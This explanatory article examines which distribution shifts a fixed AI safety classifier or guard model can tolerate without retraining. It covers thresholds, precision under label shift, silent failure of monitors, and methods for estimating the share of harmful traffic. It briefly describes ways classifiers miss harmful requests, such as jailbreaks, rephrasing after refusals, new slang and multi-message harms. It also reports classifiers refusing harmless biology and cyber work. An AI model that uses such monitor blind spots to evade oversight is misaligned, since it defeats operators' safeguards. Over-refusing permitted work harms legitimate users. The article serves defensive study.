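# Which distribution shifts a fixed safety classifier can tolerate without retraining

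## What is a fixed safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, a reply or a whole conversation for harm. Companies that run AI systems put classifiers around their main model, the guarded model, to stop harmful requests before it answers them or harmful replies before a user reads them. Many papers call the classifier a "guard model" or "guardrail". Developers train it on a set of examples labeled harmful or harmless. Real users then write in other languages, raise subjects that nobody had anticipated, or ask for harmful things more often than before. These are examples of distribution shift, which is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in training and the one in deployment.

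A fixed classifier is one whose learned weights (the numerical values that training produces) are not updated after deployment. Some distribution shifts do a classifier no damage, others require a new threshold or new instructions, and some can be fixed only by retraining. The difference matters most to the operator of a fixed classifier.

### Inputs and outputs

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) review defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety measures. They define a guardrail by a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". The content may be the request, the reply or the guarded model's internal state. If the function returns "block", the system replaces the reply with a safe one, such as a short apology. Some guardrails examine single tokens (words or parts of words), while others examine a whole message or the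 whole conversation.

Many classifiers return more than a yes or no. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, describes a model that accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a flag for each of 13 harm categories. In the guide's example, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers from Alibaba, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, as *Bielik Guard* (2026) notes. The operator then has to decide whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, which is equivalent to setting a threshold.

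### Place in a deployed system

An input filter scores a request before the guarded model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a classifier that does only this. The system can respond to the classifier's verdict by blocking the request, logging it, routing it elsewhere or passing it on for further review.

An output classifier scores the reply, either once it is complete or as the guarded model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. A reply can look innocent without the request that prompted it, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the request. The final system has two stages. First, a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and takes the guarded model's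 internal activations as input, scores every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

A refusal classifier is one whose verdict makes the system decline a request. It may check inputs, outputs or both. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with such classifiers, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A refusal can come before any output or partway through a reply, and it usually includes a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in these fields can also trigger a refusal. Developers can have another model take over a refused request.

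A refusal detector determines whether a finished reply is a refusal, which is a different task from judging whether text is harmful. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Ai2, detects refusals and also scores requests and replies for harm. The two judgements can differ on the same text. OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger a moderation flag if it discusses the harmful content.

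Researchers still measure new classifiers against fairly old ones. *UniGuard* (October 2026) uses Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 as its baselines for general requests and replies, although Meta has released a successor, Llama Guard 4. *TRACE* (2026) evaluates 18 classifiers, including NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and a model that OpenAI built on its open-weight gpt-oss. These comparisons are weak evidence of what companies deploy. Documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI is better evidence because it describes services that customers can call.

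### Thresholds and errors

The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an input. Write s(x) for the score of input x and t for the threshold, so that the classifier flags x when s(x) > t. Three error measures follow:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, P(s(x) > t | x is harmful). The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, P(s(x) > t | x is harmless).
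- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, P(x is harmful | s(x) > t).

Consider an input filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% that receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Suppose for now that 1% of the requests are harmful. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
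| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the filter flags only one harmless request in a hundred, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. The 1,000 misses may lead to fewer than 1,000 harmful answers because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the guarded model's own safety training.

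Real classifiers fall on both sides of these settings. Meta's in-house tests of Llama Guard 4 as an output filter, reproduced on NVIDIA's page for the model, gave a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English text. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of Anthropic's production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, the example filter would raise 500 flags a day instead of 18,900. The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false ones, so the false positive rate is almost certainly no higher.

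Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so developers tend to choose a tolerable false positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that flags only 1% of safe conversations of the same kind as the training data, then measure recall on failures left out of the training data. Error rates can change with the traffic as well as with the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds for their exchange classifier that gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the system's refusal rate on production traffic was 0.038%.

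### What "fixed" permits

A fixed classifier keeps its weights. Its operator may still change three other things.

The threshold is the easiest part to change. A new threshold changes which inputs are flagged but not their scores. It can therefore trade misses for false alarms or the reverse, but it cannot make the classifier better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

Some classifiers take in policy text, a written description of what counts as harmful, along with each input. NemotronGuard, for example, accepts user-defined risk categories, according to *TRACE*. New policy text can change the scores even if the weights stay the same.

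Surrounding monitors are additional components that run alongside the classifier. Feng and colleagues add a detector for conversations unlike the training data, and their combined system flags a conversation if either the detector or the classifier flags it. The detector changes which conversations the system flags without changing the classifier's own outputs.

A claim that a classifier tolerated a shift "without retraining" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the threshold, the policy text and the monitors also stayed the same. A classifier that needed a new threshold every week would still count as fixed, but its operator would need a way to find the right threshold.

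The weights can also change while the threshold stays constant. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. A customer who calls the latest version therefore does not have a fixed classifier, even if the customer never changes the settings. The dated version is closer to a fixed classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model released in September 2024 and still offered in June 2026. The evaluations in that document date from the release and do not cover later datasets or models.

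One good reason to leave a classifier's weights alone is the work involved in retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company produced a new version. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, consulted experts inside and outside the firm, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and then checked that it still caught harmful requests. The work took several weeks, and in Anthropic's tests it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

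Retraining a classifier requires labels and testing. A language model can supply labels in bulk, as one did for the 85,164 conversations on which Feng and colleagues trained their classifiers, but specialists have to decide where legitimate virology ends. People hired to break the final system of Cunningham and colleagues spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made roughly 198,000 attempts. Those results apply only to the version tested. A retrained classifier may have different weaknesses, so an operator who wants the same assurance has to repeat at least some of the work.

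Companies retrain their classifiers, often frequently at the frontier. In September 2026, a month after the biology update, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives from its newest cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the company now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. A classifier may therefore stay fixed for a few weeks between versions, or for most of two years.

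### What it means to tolerate a shift

A fixed classifier tolerates a shift if its recall and false positive rate both stay within limits the operator set in advance. For the example filter, the limits might be a recall of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. If the operator chose the limits after seeing the results, almost any outcome could be called acceptable.

How much shift a classifier can tolerate depends on how much harm a miss would do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology queries, knowing that many were harmless, because it judged that frustrating biologists was less bad than possibly contributing to a biological weapon. An operator worried about mild insults would presumably rather miss some than block harmless messages, so the same classifier may tolerate a given shift in one harm category but not in another.

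Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is a poor substitute for recall and the false positive rate because very different shifts can lower it by the same amount. On the day in the table, the example filter's accuracy is 98.91%. If a shift cuts recall to 30% and leaves the false positive rate at 1%, the filter misses 7,000 harmful requests a day and accuracy falls to 98.31%. This is far below the limit on recall. If recall instead stays at 90% and the false positive rate rises to 1.61%, the filter wrongly flags 15,900 harmless requests and accuracy also falls to 98.31%, but the false positive rate is only slightly over its limit. A filter that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.00%, higher than the working filter's.

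### Silent failure

An operator needs correct labels to compute these measures, and few are available for live traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, writes that deployed classifiers rely on stationarity, the assumption that future inputs will resemble those on which the developers calibrated the classifier. When this assumption fails, the system gives no warning. In Leong's example, a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, but it still returns a score for every input, and the operator may learn of the problem only from an offline evaluation days or weeks later.

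Missed harmful requests are harder to notice than harmless requests wrongly refused. People whose harmless requests the system refuses can see that something went wrong, and some complain. People who ask for a harmful answer and get it have no reason to complain. Human review of flagged items does not help much either, because the misses are all among the unflagged items. In the example, a reviewer who drew unflagged requests at random would read about 980 for every miss.

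Counting flags requires no labels, but a drop in the count can have more than one cause. If recall fell to 30%, the example filter's daily flags would drop from 18,900 to 12,900. They would drop by the same amount if the filter worked as before but users sent about 3,260 harmful requests a day instead of 10,000.

Some failures go unnoticed for more mundane reasons. Leong tested reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer, as safety monitors. With a limit of 16 tokens per response, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because the hidden text had used up the limit. Software that converts an empty response into a default score would not record this as a failure. For half of its scores to be valid, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached.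 Leong did not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of length, but either way, a limit tested on ordinary traffic can fail on the requests that the monitor is meant to catch.

OpenAI's moderation service can return an explicit error instead of scores when a check on generated content does not complete, which distinguishes an incomplete check from a completed one. A harassment score of 0 is still ambiguous, because the model supports that category only for text and an image sent without text always receives a 0, whatever it shows.

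## How are distribution shifts classified?

The standard classification sorts distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes. Here x is a text that the safety classifier scores, y is its correct label (harmful or harmless), and p(x, y) is the probability of receiving text x with correct label y.

### The two factorisations

The product rule of probability splits p(x, y) into two factors in either of two ways:

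p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

In p(x) p(y | x), the first factor is the mix of texts that arrive, and the second is the probability that a given text is harmful. In p(y) p(x | y), the first factor is the share of texts that are harmful, and the second describes what harmful texts look like and what harmless texts look like. Each of the three standard shifts is a change in one factor while its partner in the same product stays constant:

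- Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y | x) alone. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Before an election, users ask a chatbot far more questions about voting. A request for help with forging ballots is as harmful as it was, and a question about polling hours is as harmless, but both arrive more often.
- Label shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) alone. A chatbot's operator stops asking for a phone number at sign-up, and the share of harmful requests rises from 1% to 3%. The harmful requests look like the earlier harmful ones, and the harmless requests like the earlier harmless ones.
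- Concept shift changes p(y | x) and leaves p(x) alone. An operator that used to allow detailed questions about picking locks decides to prohibit them. Users send the same messages as before, but the correct label for some of them is now different.

A change in one factorisation usually affects the other. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless requests ask, in the same words, how to unlock a phone without its passcode. The request is harmful if the phone is stolen, which cannot be determined from the text. If 1% of 1,000,000 daily requests are harmful, 200 harmful and 990 harmless requests take this form, so about 17% of them are harmful. If the harmful share of all requests rises to 3%, the counts become 600 and 970, and about 38% are harmful. The label shift has changed p(y | x) for this text although the rules stayed the same. Identifying the type of a shift therefore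 requires knowing what stayed constant as well as what changed.

### Where the three types come from

The term "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper considers a model fitted to inputs from one distribution and evaluated on inputs from another, and corrects for the difference by giving some training examples more weight than others. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true relationship between inputs and outputs, equal weights are best in very large samples, so the shift requires no correction.

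This result matters for fixed classifiers, although their operators can't use reweighting, which is a form of training. A classifier that labeled every text correctly would still do so under any mix of texts. Covariate shift raises a real classifier's error rates only when it makes the texts that the classifier mislabels more common.

In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) collected scattered research on distribution shift, which they call "dataset shift". Their example is an email spam filter that took years to build, during which the types of spam changed. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey discusses covariate shift, prior probability shift (an older name for label shift), sample selection bias, imbalanced data and two other cases.

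In an experiment in the same volume, Amir Globerson and his coauthors trained two linear spam classifiers on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested them on 7,500 emails from three others. The change of inbox is mainly a covariate shift, provided that the inbox owners agree about what counts as spam. A standard classifier labeled 77.2% of the new emails correctly, compared with 86.6% for a classifier trained to withstand the loss of its most informative words. The second classifier also ranked spam above legitimate email more reliably, so a better threshold does not explain the whole gain. The damage a shift does therefore depends partly on how the developers trained the classifier.

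In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the vocabulary by proposing formal definitions of covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. They found that researchers used different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. One paper defined covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), which the usual definition holds constant. They also noted that the 2009 volume had not mentioned concept shift, which other researchers had studied as "concept drift".

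### Causal direction

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift only for problems in which the label causes the input. Their example of the first kind is credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether fraud has taken place. In medical diagnosis, the disease is the label and causes the symptoms, which are the input. Later users of the scheme often drop this causal condition.

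Such a condition makes sense because events often change a cause without changing how it produces its effect. An epidemic increases the number of people with influenza, which changes p(y), but it need not alter the symptoms of influenza, p(x | y). If p(x | y) stays the same, this is a label shift. If the virus mutated and produced new symptoms, p(x | y) would change, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this a concept shift. In fraud detection, they would use that name only for a change in p(y | x).

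As a result, the same event can have two names. Suppose people who want harmful answers adopt new slang, while the share of harmful requests and the rules stay the same. If the text causes the label, this is a covariate shift, because p(x) has changed and p(y | x) has not. If the label causes the text, it is a concept shift, because p(x | y) has changed and p(y) has not.

Whether the input causes a harm label or the label causes the input depends on how people assign the label. Under a written policy, a labeler applies rules to the text, so the text causes the label, as in fraud detection. The writer's purpose influences the text, but it is not the label. For example, a novelist and a poisoner may send the same question about a toxin, and a policy that judges only the text must give both questions the same label.

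Taken strictly, this answer makes label shift a special case of covariate shift. If the text alone determines the label, p(y | x) is 0 or 1 for every text, and a rise in the share of harmful requests cannot change it. Under label shift, such a rise makes every harmful text more common by one factor and every harmless text rarer by another. Label shift still deserves its own name because it does not change p(x | y), so a fixed classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

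But some real policies refer to the user's purpose, as in the example of the locked phone, and labelers disagree about borderline texts. In these cases p(y | x) lies between 0 and 1, and neither causal direction fits completely. Defining the types by the factors alone is more practical, and *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) does this. According to the survey, concept shift originally meant a change in p(y | x), and other authors later extended the term to other conditional distributions. The original meaning is more useful for safety classifiers because it separates a change in the rules from a change in wording.

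### Inputs inside and outside the training support

Covariate shift includes two cases that require very different things of a classifier. In the first, familiar inputs occur in new proportions. In the second, some inputs could not have occurred in training because they lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce.

A shift inside the support can still cause errors. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the input is a single number, and the correct label switches around zero. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the deployment inputs around −1 and 1. The labeling rule is the same, but the share of inputs within 0.5 of the switch rises from about 2% to about 22%. A small error in the classifier's boundary would barely affect accuracy on the training inputs but could reduce it considerably in deployment. For a safety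 classifier, the equivalent is an increase in borderline requests of a kind already in the training set.

The training data contain no direct evidence about the correct label for inputs outside the training distribution's support. The usual correction for covariate shift fails on these inputs. It weights each training example by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training, but inputs outside the support have zero probability in training, so there are no examples to weight and the ratio is undefined. The classifier still scores these inputs, and may well be right if the patterns it learned apply to them, but only a test on labeled examples can establish this.

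The strict definition of support is hard to apply to text. Almost every long message is new word for word, yet a probability model of language may assign a tiny but nonzero probability to nearly any string. In practice, what matters is whether the training set had enough similar examples, and messages can be similar in some respects but not others. A request for bomb-making instructions in Tamil may cover a familiar subject in an unfamiliar language. Calling an input "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is therefore not very informative without specifying how it differs from the training data.

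Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also separate the conditions a system is meant to handle from the conditions its model has learned to handle. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions, while a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside them, but the model may not have learned it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings the developers chose. For a chatbot offered only in English, a message in Tamil is like the Chinese sign, and the operator can turn it away. An English request for a rare kind of harm is like the rare European sign. It is within the intended conditions, so the operator cannot turn it away on the same grounds.

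Developers can create a shift by how they collect training data, a problem called sample selection bias. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat it as a cause of shift rather than a type. Selection that depends only on the text may produce a covariate shift, and selection that depends only on the label may produce a label shift. For example, if a developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests but 1% of requests in deployment are harmful, the classifier faces a label shift from the first day.

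The problem is harder to correct in credit scoring. A lender learns who repays only from the applicants it approved, so rejected applicants never enter the next training set. An operator who draws new training examples only from flagged traffic likewise has no examples of the texts that the old classifier let through. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "censorship" for the extreme case, in which some inputs have no chance of selection, and warn that it causes problems for the standard corrections.

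### Old and new classes

The three standard types also assume that the set of possible labels stays the same. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in the labels, which include both new classes and new definitions of existing ones. They count a new class as a label shift, a term that usually covers only changes in the proportions of existing classes.

Whether a new harm adds a class depends on the classifier's outputs. If the classifier returns only "harmful" or "harmless", a new harm doesn't add a class. For example, if a new kind of fraud appears and the policy already prohibits fraud in general, the labeling rule is unchanged and the event is a covariate shift, probably outside the training support. If the classifier has a fixed list of categories, such as the 13 in OpenAI's moderation model, a harm that fits none of them is a new class for which the classifier has no output.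 The classifier may still give the new harm a high score in a similar category, so the operator can block it, but reports by category will be wrong.

### One-off and continuing changes

Shifts can also be classified by when they happen, separately from what changes. A non-sequential shift is a single change between training and deployment, after which inputs are independent draws from a new but stable distribution. A sequential shift unfolds over time, or makes later inputs depend on earlier inputs or on the classifier's own decisions. Barrainkua and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate deployment in a different population from deployment in a population that evolves. Globerson and his coauthors describe spam filtering, where inputs also depend on the classifier's decisions, as a game in which spammers change their messages in reaction to the filter. According to Moreno-Torres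 and colleagues, such an opponent can introduce any type of shift. An operator can measure the effect of a non-sequential shift once and rely on the result, but a continuing shift may soon make the result out of date. Researchers have finer classifications for patterns of gradual change and for systems that interact with their users.

### Ten deployment events

The table sorts ten events by what mainly changes and by timing. The last column marks the events that fit the scheme badly. Each entry describes a typical case, and an event could belong to a different type depending on the deployment.

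| Event | What mainly changes | Closest type | Timing | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major news event | Mix of subjects | Covariate shift | Sequential | Good |
| Easier sign-up attracts more malicious users | Share of harmful requests | Label shift | Non-sequential | Good |
| New slang for a familiar harm | Wording of harmful requests | Covariate shift, partly outside the support | Sequential | Good |
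| Revised policy | Correct labels of some texts | Concept shift | Non-sequential | Good |
| Launch in a new country | Languages, subjects, harmful share and sometimes correct labels | Several at once | Non-sequential | **Poor** |
| New harm category | Mix of texts, and sometimes correct labels | Covariate or concept shift | Either | **Poor** |
| New guarded model | Replies at once, requests later | Depends on what the classifier scores | Non-sequential, then sequential | **Poor** |
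| Guarded model gains tools | Kinds of material to screen | Covariate shift outside the support | Sequential | **Poor** |
| Harm spread over many messages | Meaning of each message in its context | None for single messages | Sequential | **Poor** |
| Users rephrase requests after a refusal | Wording, in reaction to the classifier | Covariate shift | Sequential | **Poor** |

A launch in a new country is hard to assign to one standard type of shift because several things change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, but they considered these rarer than the standard types and impossible to solve at the time. Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts are compound, meaning that the distributions of several variables change at once. Neither group counted cases. The later view is more plausible for safety classifiers,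 since a new country brings different languages and users at once, and its laws may prohibit speech that was legal in the old market.

A new harm category is hard to classify because the operator's announcement may not show whether the old rules already covered the harm. If they did, the correct labels stay the same and only the inputs are new. If the operator is prohibiting something it used to allow, the correct labels change as well.

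Replacing the guarded model affects input and output classifiers differently. An output classifier immediately receives replies in a different style, and the share of harmful replies may rise or fall. An input classifier receives the same kinds of requests as before until users discover what the new model can do and begin to ask for it.

Tools such as a web browser or a command line add web pages, commands and their results to the material that needs screening. A classifier that accepts text can score all of these, so the change formally counts as a covariate shift outside the support. But whether a command to delete files is harmful depends on whose files they are, which the command alone does not show. The same problem arises when a user spreads a harmful request over many individually harmless messages. Defining x as the whole conversation lets the scheme cover this case in principle,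 but a classifier that reads one message at a time does not receive that x.

The three types are also difficult to apply when users rephrase requests after a refusal. They compare a training distribution with a deployment distribution, which in this case depends on the classifier. If the operator lowers the threshold, more requests are refused, more users rephrase, and the mix of texts changes again.

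## What if only the share of harmful requests changes?

Under pure label shift, only the share of harmful requests changes. A fixed classifier keeps its recall and false positive rate, but its precision changes.

### Error rates under label shift

Recall at threshold t is a sum of probabilities:

recall = Σ p(x | harmful), over every text x with s(x) > t

The classifier's weights determine s(x), and label shift doesn't change p(x | harmful), so recall at any given threshold stays the same. The false positive rate also stays the same, because label shift doesn't change p(x | harmless) either. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove more generally that under label shift the outputs of any fixed function of the input keep the same distribution within each true class.

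The classifier also ranks requests as well as before. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged because the distributions of harmful requests and of harmless requests each stay the same.

A fixed classifier therefore tolerates any pure label shift, although the operator may still find the result unacceptable. If the harmful share in the running example rises from 1% to 10%, a classifier with 90% recall lets through 10,000 harmful requests a day instead of 1,000.

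### Precision

Let π be the harmful share, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A fraction πr of all requests are harmful and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π)f are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the example filter, with r = 90%, f = 1% and 1,000,000 requests a day, the formula gives:

| Harmful share | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
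|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

If the share of harmful requests falls, the classifier still blocks almost the same number of harmless requests, but its precision drops because there are fewer harmful requests to flag. At a share of 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 11 false alarms for every correct flag.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds that a flag is correct equal π/(1 − π) multiplied by r/f. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, r/f must rise about tenfold to keep precision the same. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate reaches 47.4% precision when the harmful share is 0.1%. How much precision an operator needs depends on what a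 flag triggers. The paper suggests that more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

### The best threshold

Suppose a higher threshold would give the example filter a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. When 1% of requests are harmful, the filter would then miss 1,000 more harmful requests a day and block 7,920 fewer harmless ones, so the higher threshold is better if a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. That limit is 0.72 times when 10% of requests are harmful and about 80 times when 0.1% are. An operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore use the lower threshold at 1% and 10%, and the higher one at 0.1%.

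The share of harmful requests can also change which classifier is best. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models used as content moderators by their average loss per item, (1 − π)f + πλ(1 − r), where π is the share of items that are harmful, f is the fraction of harmless items flagged, r is the fraction of harmful items caught, and λ is the loss from a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items but flagged 10% of harmless ones, had the lowest loss when at most 5% of items were harmful. Qwen2.5-32B, which missed 9% and flagged 19%, had the lowest loss in most other cases.

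The result for OLMo depends heavily on λ. At a 5% share of harmful requests, with misses and false alarms weighted equally (λ = 1), the formula gives a cost of 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, but only 0.05 for a moderator that flags nothing. Anyone who runs a safety classifier presumably thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

### Correcting scores for a new share

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the requests with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Scores calibrated at one harmful share are wrong at another. If the share changes from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

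new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In the phone-unlocking example, increasing the share of harmful requests from 1% to 3% multiplies the odds of harm by 3.06, so the probability of harm rises from 17% to 38%.

The correction is much larger for a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the correction divides those odds by 99, and the probability of harm falls to 8%. A request then needs an original score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being harmful.

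The correction never changes how the requests rank. Correcting all the scores and keeping a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.99, so the operator doesn't need to retrain the classifier.

Default thresholds often assume that harmful and harmless requests are equally common. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. By default, it flags the text when the first probability is higher, meaning the logarithm of their ratio is above 0. If 1% of requests are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the cutoff should be ln 99, or about 4.6.

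### Estimating the share without labels

The operator has to know the new share to apply the correction. Counting the requests the classifier flags gives a poor estimate. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models often labeled 60–70% of sentences harmful in datasets where the true share was 10–40%.

If the operator knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count. Let a be the fraction of requests flagged. Under label shift, r and f keep their old values, so:

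a = π′r + (1 − π′)f, and therefore π′ = (a − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the example filter flags 36,700 of a day's 1,000,000 requests. The estimated share of harmful requests is (0.0367 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 3%. Lipton and colleagues call this method black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. With more than two classes, the method replaces r and f with a table of predicted against true labels.

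Marco Saerens and his coauthors proposed another method in 2002, which uses the scores themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps:

1. Start with the old share as the estimate.
2. Correct every score as if the current estimate were the true share.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new estimate.
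4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This example applies expectation maximization (EM) to the same day's traffic, starting from an estimate of 1%. At that share, a flagged request has a 47.6% chance of being harmful and an unflagged one about 0.1%. Averaging these chances over the 36,700 flagged and 963,300 unflagged requests gives a new estimate of 1.85%. The next three rounds give 2.49%, 2.80% and 2.93%, and the estimate settles at 3%.

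The methods agree here because both used only flags. With full scores, EM can also distinguish a 0.6 from a 0.99, but it needs those scores to be calibrated. In image-classification experiments, Alexandari and colleagues got the best results by calibrating the scores before running EM, using a method that also removed any overall tendency to score too high or too low. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with this calibration as the best-performing earlier method.

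Alexandari and colleagues also recommend starting from the classifier's average score on held-out training data instead of the true share of examples labeled harmful. Otherwise, a classifier whose scores are too high could cause EM to estimate an increase in harmful requests when nothing has changed.

Both methods assume that p(x | y) has not changed and that the training data included both harmful and harmless requests. Black box estimation also requires r and f to differ, because a classifier that flags both classes at the same rate provides no information about the share. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), EM still works if p(x | harmful) and p(x | harmless) both change, provided that their ratio stays the same for every text.

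The estimate is also sensitive to errors in f when harm is rare. If the true false positive rate is 1.5% instead of 1% and the true share is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.66%, more than six times the true share. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that balanced tests can miss an error of half a percentage point. In its email example, that error increases the number of legitimate messages sent for review from 500 to 750 a day. Even a test on 10,000 harmless requests measures a false positive rate of 1% only to within about 0.2 percentage points.

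### Calibration of safety classifiers

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies.

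More recent results are mixed. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Hu found an average ECE of about 13% for four dedicated safety classifiers on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose models. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single constant, reduced the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of their decisions.

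About half of Hu's test items are harmful, so his calibration figures apply to traffic with about that share of harmful requests. Even a classifier with no calibration error on this test would need its scores corrected for traffic in which 1% of requests are harmful.

Some classifiers have no usable range of scores to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that outputs only a label with one that generates reasoning first. The label-only classifier had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning classifier gave 99.8% of inputs a score of zero or one, and it kept about a tenth of its recall when its false positive rate was capped at 1%. An operator could still use its flags to estimate the harmful share, but would have little room to adjust the threshold.

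### Balanced tests and real traffic

The share of harmful requests in real traffic is usually far below 50%, and it depends on what counts as harmful. In *TWGuard*'s (2026) data from Taiwanese users, 7.2% of items were unsafe. The share is probably much lower for the weapons-related harms that Cunningham and colleagues target. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so if it caught at least half of the harmful exchanges, such exchanges made up at most 0.1% of that traffic.

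*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how misleading a good ranking score can be when attacks are rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs contained attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one, and 0.4% when 0.1% did. By the odds formula, its precision would be about 80% on a test set in which half the runs contained attacks.

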